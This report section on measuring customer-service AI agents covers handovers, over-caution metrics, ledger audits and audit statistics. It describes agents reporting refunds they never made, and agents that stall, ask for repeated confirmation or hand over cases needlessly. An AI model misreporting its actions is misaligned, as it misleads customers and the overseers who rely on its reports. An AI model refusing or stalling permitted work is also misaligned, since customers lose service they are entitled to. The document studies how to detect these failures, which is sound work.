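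### When to hand a case over

A low confidence score can trigger a handover automatically. Huang and Mueller (2025), in *Automated Hallucination Correction for AI Agents*, tested this on τ²-bench with a scoring product from their own company, Cleanlab, so the test was not independent. The software scores every message and tool call before it takes effect. If a score is too low, the case goes to an employee or the agent rewrites the message. Huang and Mueller report that these methods cut failure rates by up to 50%.

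When the agent hands some cases to employees, that failure rate covers only the cases it kept. A buyer also needs to know how many cases it handed over, and how many of those it would have handled correctly. False alarms accumulate when the software scores every message. If it wrongly flags 2% of good messages, independently of one another, it will interrupt about a third of good 20-message runs (1 − 0.98²⁰). Some flags also concern harmless steps, such as an unnecessary lookup in one of Cleanlab's examples. Scoring only write actions would produce fewer of these flags.

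*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with real customers at the Chinese shopping platform Taobao. It covered 647 customer-service workers and 680,676 chats in August 2024. Some workers supervised an AI agent that handled standard requests, and took over when software raised an alarm or when they chose to. They took over in 65% of the agent's 11,069 chats. The table compares those chats with similar ones that a person handled from the start.

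| Why the employee took over | Share of chats | Length of chat | Customer rating (out of 5) | Contacted again within a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software found a request beyond the agent's ability | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software detected a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +40.8% | −0.93 | +6 points |
| The employee decided to | 12.3% | +9.5% | −0.52 | −3.2 points (weak evidence) |
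| No handover | 35.0% | −64.6% | −0.86 | No clear change |

Technical handovers preserved quality but took longer than sending the customer straight to a person. The cost *H* in the break-even rule should therefore include the time lost before the handover. The software usually detected frustration late in the chat, and employees then sent fewer messages and did less to find a solution. Wang and colleagues' conclusion that early handover matters is plausible, but they matched chats on characteristics of the customer, worker and request, and couldn't match on frustration that arose during the chat. Some of the frustrated customers might also have been unhappy if a person had handled the chat from the start.

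The 65% figure comes from a 2024 system, so it is weak evidence about current agents. The timing problem probably remains, because an early handover wastes less of the customer's time but confidence scores tend to be more informative late in a run.

### Measuring excessive caution

An agent can also fail by refusing, asking again or handing over when it should act. In one of Chen and colleagues' airline runs, the customer agreed to a new itinerary, but the ordinary agent kept discussing where to send the refund and never changed the booking. In another, the agent correctly refused to remove a checked bag, then failed to make the flight change the policy allowed. Their system includes a prompt for agents that ask for confirmation a second time instead of acting.

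*SCOPE* (2026) measures excessive handover using two separate judgments, whether the case warranted a handover and whether the agent's reply made one. A reply that only gives the customer a phone number or a general support link doesn't count as a handover. The score is the share of cases in which the two judgments agree.

That share can hide the problem, as an example with 1,000 cases shows.

| | Agent hands over | Agent keeps the case |
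|---|---|---|
| Handover warranted | 70 | 30 |
| Handover not warranted | 80 | 820 |

The agent makes the right handover decision in 89% of cases, but an agent that never handed over a case would be right in 90%. A tester should therefore report the two error rates separately. This agent misses 30 of the 100 handovers it should make (30%) and hands over 80 of the 900 cases it should keep (8.9%). At $6 each, the 80 needless handovers cost $480. The 30 missed ones could cost up to $6,000 if each led to a $200 mistake.

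Tests of refusals also need to include permitted requests, because a test with only forbidden requests can make overly strict rules look ideal. In the comparison by Kang and colleagues, rules written in code gave Claude a perfect score on tasks it should refuse but cut its successes on tasks that needed a write by more than half.

A company should count the cases that reach an employee as well as the messages that offer one. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) reports a randomised trial of a redesigned assistant with 2,674 users. The share of replies offering to connect the customer with a person fell from 9.56% to 2.49%, and the share routing the customer to a person on request fell from 5.60% to 3.08%. Actual handovers hardly changed, going from 8.56% to 8.20%, so the new assistant saved employees little work.

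### California's rule on reaching a person

A California law, AB 1609, will regulate some handovers at large companies from 1 January 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). It applies to businesses that have more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally and serve customers living in California, according to the text of the law in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026).

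During regular business hours, these companies must give customers a simple way to ask for a person. They must then make a good-faith effort either to connect the customer within 15 minutes or to offer a specific appointment within one business day. After connecting the customer, they must try to keep each wait to 15 minutes and the total to an hour. They also may not present a chatbot as human.

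A company meets the duty's good-faith standard if it takes commercially reasonable measures designed to achieve compliance. The 15-minute limit doesn't apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail. Hospitals' healthcare communications and consumer reporting agencies are exempt, as are some telecom and water services. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one.

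Within those limits, the break-even rule can't justify keeping a customer with the agent after they ask for a person, however likely the agent is to be right. A tester should count handovers to these customers' requested person as warranted, and include customers who ask in different ways, such as "agent", "let me talk to somebody" or a menu choice. The test should also record how long the customer waits, since an agent can promise a person within seconds even when none is free for an hour.

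## Measuring an agent that already serves customers

A live service has no answer key, so when a customer asks to cancel a Denver flight, someone has to work out the right outcome afterwards from the conversation, the records and the policy. The work also keeps changing, because customers bring new problems after a storm or a price rise, the company rewrites its rules, and a supplier replaces the model. Serious errors are rare, so a sample of a few dozen conversations may contain none.

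Many teams have little basis for measuring their agents. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 systems in production or pilot use. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of test tasks with expected results. Of the 31 survey respondents who described their methods, 74% had people check the outputs and 52% used a model to judge them. *AlphaEval* (2026) reports a survey of 27 AI product companies, in which 63% had little confidence that model updates improved their product and about a quarter had no explicit criteria for evaluating it. Both samples are small and cover many kinds of agent, so they are weak evidence about customer-service agents.

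### Comparing every claim with the ledger

The first check compares the agent's claims with the ledger, the system that records which payments and bookings exist. It covers every conversation and needs no judgment about policy. The earlier comparison of claims with tool calls isn't enough, because a payment provider can reject a refund after the refund tool has accepted it.

1. Match each action that the agent reported as done to a ledger entry, allowing the usual time for a payment to clear.
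2. Go the other way too. For each change the agent made in the ledger, look for the customer's request and the agent's message about it.
3. Send mismatches to an employee, who may be able to correct them before the customer notices.

Step 1 finds the $360 refund that the agent announced but never made. Step 2 finds a refund paid twice, or a fraud dispute that the customer never asked for. A language model can list the agent's claims for step 1, but people should review a sample of its lists, because nobody will check a claim that the model missed.

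In *CARE*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) test a food-delivery agent that can issue refunds. In their simulations, they check the business records to determine whether a refund happened, whatever the agent wrote. Some commercial metrics are weaker evidence. For example, AWS says that Amazon's contact-centre product uses a language model to grade the agent's choice of tools. A good grade doesn't establish that a refund was paid.

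The comparison misses wrong actions that the agent reports truthfully. If the agent cancels the wrong booking and tells the customer which one it cancelled, the message and the ledger match. A person has to read the conversation to find that mistake.

### Drawing and grading an audit sample

Auditors should choose conversations at random, but take a larger share of those with write actions, where mistakes do the most damage. For example, an airline that can audit 400 of its agent's 10,000 monthly conversations would audit more than 4% of those with write actions and less than 4% of the rest.

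| | Conversations | Audited | With a confident wrong action | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a write action | 2,000 | 300 | 9 | 3% |
| Without one | 8,000 | 100 | 1 | 1% |

Ten errors in 400 audits looks like 2.5%, but that figure is too high because the riskier group makes up most of the sample. The airline has to weight each group by its share of all conversations:

0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.4%, or about 140 conversations a month.

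The second group also needs auditing, because it includes conversations where the agent announces a refund without calling the refund tool. The group's 1% error rate is based on a single error, so the true rate could easily be several times higher.

Graders need the policy that was in force when the agent acted. Jiang and colleagues judge every failure against that policy, and they separate the model's mistakes from faults in the instructions, the tools and the surrounding software. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) reports that at Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million customers, three analysts labelled each example in the evaluation sets and explained their decisions in writing, and the majority decided the label. An audit can use the same procedure on at least part of its sample to measure how often graders disagree.

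Serious errors should have their own line in the results. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety violations out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would look good on average.

### How much a clean audit proves

The earlier 3/*N* rule for test cases also applies to a random audit, and it follows from a short calculation. If an agent makes a serious error in a share *p* of its runs, the chance that *n* randomly chosen runs contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

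(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 300 clean runs the limit is 1%, so showing a rate clearly below 1% takes more runs.

Finding even one error raises the limit considerably.

| Serious errors found | Upper limit | With 300 runs | Runs needed for a limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 1.0% | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 1.6% | 4,700 |
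| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 2.1% | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.8/*n* | 2.6% | 7,800 |

These limits assume that the graders notice every serious error. If they notice only 80%, the limit for 300 clean runs rises to 1.25%. Each limit also applies to only one version of the agent. A company that audits 100 runs a week and changes the agent every four weeks never has more than 400 audits of the same version, so it can't get the limit below 0.75%. For rarer errors, it has to rely on measures that cover every conversation, such as the ledger comparison and rules enforced in code.

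### Estimating the error rate from a detector

A detector can cover conversations that nobody has time to read, but the share it flags is not the error rate. Advani's word-counting detector flagged 10% of runs. It was right about half of them (its precision) and caught 72% of the false successes (its recall). With these figures, the earlier formula gave an error rate of about 7%. On 10,000 conversations, the detector would flag 1,000, people would confirm 500, and the formula would estimate 694 false successes in all. The true share in Advani's data was 7.0%, counting only false and true successes. However, Advani's intervals for precision (40% to 60%) and recall (63% to 80%) are wide, and combining their extremes gives an error rate anywhere from 5.0% to 9.5%.

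A company that audits only flagged conversations can overestimate or underestimate how common false successes are. Half of the flagged conversations contain one, which is about seven times the true rate across all conversations. But the 500 confirmed cases undercount the total, because another 194 are in conversations that nobody read. If the detector gets worse, the company will find fewer errors and may conclude that the agent has improved.

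Precision also depends on how often the agent fails, so last month's figure may be wrong this month. It is safer to use the catch rate *R* and the false-alarm rate *F*, the share of good conversations that the detector flags. If *π* is the error rate, the flagged share is

*r* = *πR* + (1 − *π*)*F*, so *π* = (*r* − *F*) / (*R* − *F*).

In the example, *F* is about 5.4%. Suppose the flagged share drops to 7% the next month with the same threshold. The old precision would give an error rate of 4.9%, but this formula gives 2.4%, because the agent now makes fewer errors and so a larger share of the flags are false alarms.

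*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends an equivalent correction for language-model judges. If a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones, an agent that is right 95% of the time will score 87%, and one that is right 50% of the time will score 60%. To make the correction, people have to label a sample of answers to measure the judge's two rates, and the confidence interval around the result has to include the uncertainty from that sample.

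The correction can also make the estimate worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, finds that the correction becomes unstable when *R* − *F* is small. For Advani's best judge, the difference was only about five percentage points. If the true error rate were 7%, underestimating that judge's false-alarm rate by one percentage point would raise the estimate to about 22%. The same mistake with the word-counting detector would raise it to about 8%.

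Reusing the rates after changing the model is risky too. Fiedler used judges to compare two models on biology questions. For one judge, the equivalent of *R* − *F* was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. On those questions, a comparison that applied one set of rates to both models confidently ranked the worse model first. A company that replaces its agent's model therefore needs newly labelled conversations.

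Auditing some of the unflagged conversations avoids these assumptions. Suppose people check all 1,000 flagged conversations and find 500 false successes. They also check a random 300 of the other 9,000 and find six. That rate of 2% suggests about 180 false successes among all 9,000. The estimated total is then 680, or 6.8% of the 10,000 conversations, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points.

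### Rerunning the tests after a change

An audit finds errors after they have affected customers. A fixed test set can catch some of them earlier if the company reruns it whenever it changes the model, instructions, tools or policy. When a policy change alters the correct outcomes, testers have to update the answer keys and rerun the old agent too, so that they can compare both versions on the same test.

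Switching to a better model can break an agent. When Nubank moved its card-delivery agent from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the new model stopped looking up customer data before it answered. Nobody had told either model to do this, but GPT-4.1 had inferred it from the context. One added instruction fixed the problem, and the GPT-5 version did better in tests and with customers. Pan and colleagues describe a team that had to keep older models running because newer ones broke its agent.

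Gupta and colleagues run all their tests before changing models, but say that a change to one step of a routine doesn't require retesting the entire prompt. Rerunning everything seems safer, because in the routing study described earlier, the version with extra care for difficult requests solved 12 fewer of the other shop tasks with one model. Testing only the difficult requests would not have revealed that drop.

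Nubank then gives a new version 1% to 5% of its traffic. This limits how many customers a bad version can reach, but it provides little evidence about rare errors. For the airline with 10,000 conversations a month, 1% is 100 conversations. If none of them contains a serious error, the upper limit on the serious error rate is still 3%.

### Resolution, containment and satisfaction

Companies seldom publish error rates. More often they publish a containment rate, the share of conversations that end without involving an employee, or a resolution rate, the share in which the agent solved the problem. Companies that sell agents define resolution in different ways, so the rate may be less strict than it sounds. Salesforce's *AI Customer Service Automation in Australia* warns that most platforms have no standard measure, and that "handled by AI" may include cases the agent passed to a person.

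The software company Intercom charges $0.99 for each case that its agent, Fin, resolves. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* explains that a case counts as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. Customers who leave in frustration count too, unless Fin detects the frustration and hands them over. Fin's *AI Resolution Rate* uses a stricter definition, which also requires that the customer not need to contact support again about the same problem. It puts the industry average for new deployments at 40% to 60%. This is a seller's figure, and it could mean quite different things under the two definitions.

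Zendesk, another support-software company, has distinguished "contained" from "verified" resolutions since May 2026. If the customer hasn't followed up within 72 hours, a language model reads the conversation and decides whether the agent resolved the request. Zendesk's description mentions only the text of the conversation, not the company's records. A false success can pass both companies' rules.

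| Time | What happens | How the case could count |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | The agent says $360 is on its way but never calls the refund tool. The customer writes "OK, thanks" | Confirmed resolution at Intercom |
| Day 3 | The customer is still waiting for the money. A model reads a conversation that looks complete | Verified resolution at Zendesk |
| Day 10 | The money hasn't arrived, and the customer writes again | Intercom cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation |

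If the customer phones instead, or starts a new chat, the company has to connect the two contacts itself. To expose false refunds, it should match repeat contacts by customer and booking across every channel, over a period longer than a refund takes. Customers come back for many reasons, so it should also compare the repeat-contact rate with the rate for cases its employees handled. Some errors still won't show up in repeat contacts, since a customer who receives $420 instead of $360 is unlikely to complain.

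Companies often survey customers' satisfaction too early to detect a false success. Nubank asks customers immediately after the conversation how likely they are to recommend the service. A customer who was falsely promised a refund may still be pleased at that point. Gupta and colleagues also point out that a company can raise satisfaction by sending hard cases and frustrated customers straight to employees, but this lowers the share of conversations the agent handles alone. The two figures are therefore hard to interpret separately.

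### Live results and test scores

The most informative live error rate comes from the technology company T-Tech, whose agent answers questions about referral bonuses. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned conversations to this agent or an older scripted bot for eight days, about 17,500 to each.

| | Older bot | New agent |
|---|---|---|
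| Closed without an employee | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Customer returned within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| At least one error, in expert review | 25.9% | 9.3% |

The fall in repeat contacts is a good sign that the agent didn't close more cases just by making customers give up. In a separate review of 722 conversation segments, experts found critical errors in 0.7%, with a 95% interval of 0.3% to 1.6%. That is about five segments, so the rate is uncertain but well below T-Tech's acceptance threshold of 5%. The agent's tools only read information, so these errors are wrong answers and don't include wrong refunds or cancellations.

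The same study compares test scores with live results for three versions of the agent. A judge scored the tests, and experts counted the critical errors in live conversations.

| Version | Test answers with unsupported claims or broken rules | Test replies that met the customer's need | Live cases closed without an employee | Live critical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to imitate a stronger model | 13.6% | 80.4% | 82.2% | 3.1% |
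| Rewarded partly for style | 23.5% | 72.4% | 78.6% | 2.8% |
| Final version | 8.6% | 71.5% | 84.4% | 0.9% |

The final version had the lowest helpfulness score in the test but closed the most cases. It also made the fewest unsupported claims in the test and the fewest critical errors in service. Of the other two versions, however, the one with fewer unsupported claims made more critical errors. Part of the mismatch may come from the test set, which contained only requests that the older bot had failed to handle. Three versions are too few to establish which test scores predict live errors, but they do show that a helpfulness score can be misleading.

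Nubank's results are more encouraging. Among the original card-delivery agent and ten later versions, those that failed fewer test checks also had more satisfied customers and passed fewer cases to employees. The two with the largest improvements in testing, V8 and V10, had the largest gains in satisfaction. But the later versions also gained new tools, including one that could reissue a card, and these tools could have improved both numbers. The live results also measure what customers thought of the service and whether they needed an employee, not whether the agent's actions were correct.

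Jiang and colleagues come closest to reporting an error rate for an agent that can issue refunds. Their model serves customers of Keeta, Meituan's food-delivery business, in seven regions. Over five rounds of training the model on its own mistakes, the share of simulated conversations with a confirmed failure fell from 6.42% to 1.97%. The share for GPT-5.4, which the model was meant to replace, was 4.60%. The researchers report that customer satisfaction in live service rose from 4.6 points below GPT-5.4's to 1.7 points above it, but they don't give a rate of wrong refunds.

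There are no public figures for how often a live customer-service agent refunds the wrong amount or cancels the wrong booking, how often employees reverse the agent's actions, or how many of the actions it reports are missing from the ledger. A company that logs every tool call, as Nubank does, already has much of the data needed to calculate these figures.
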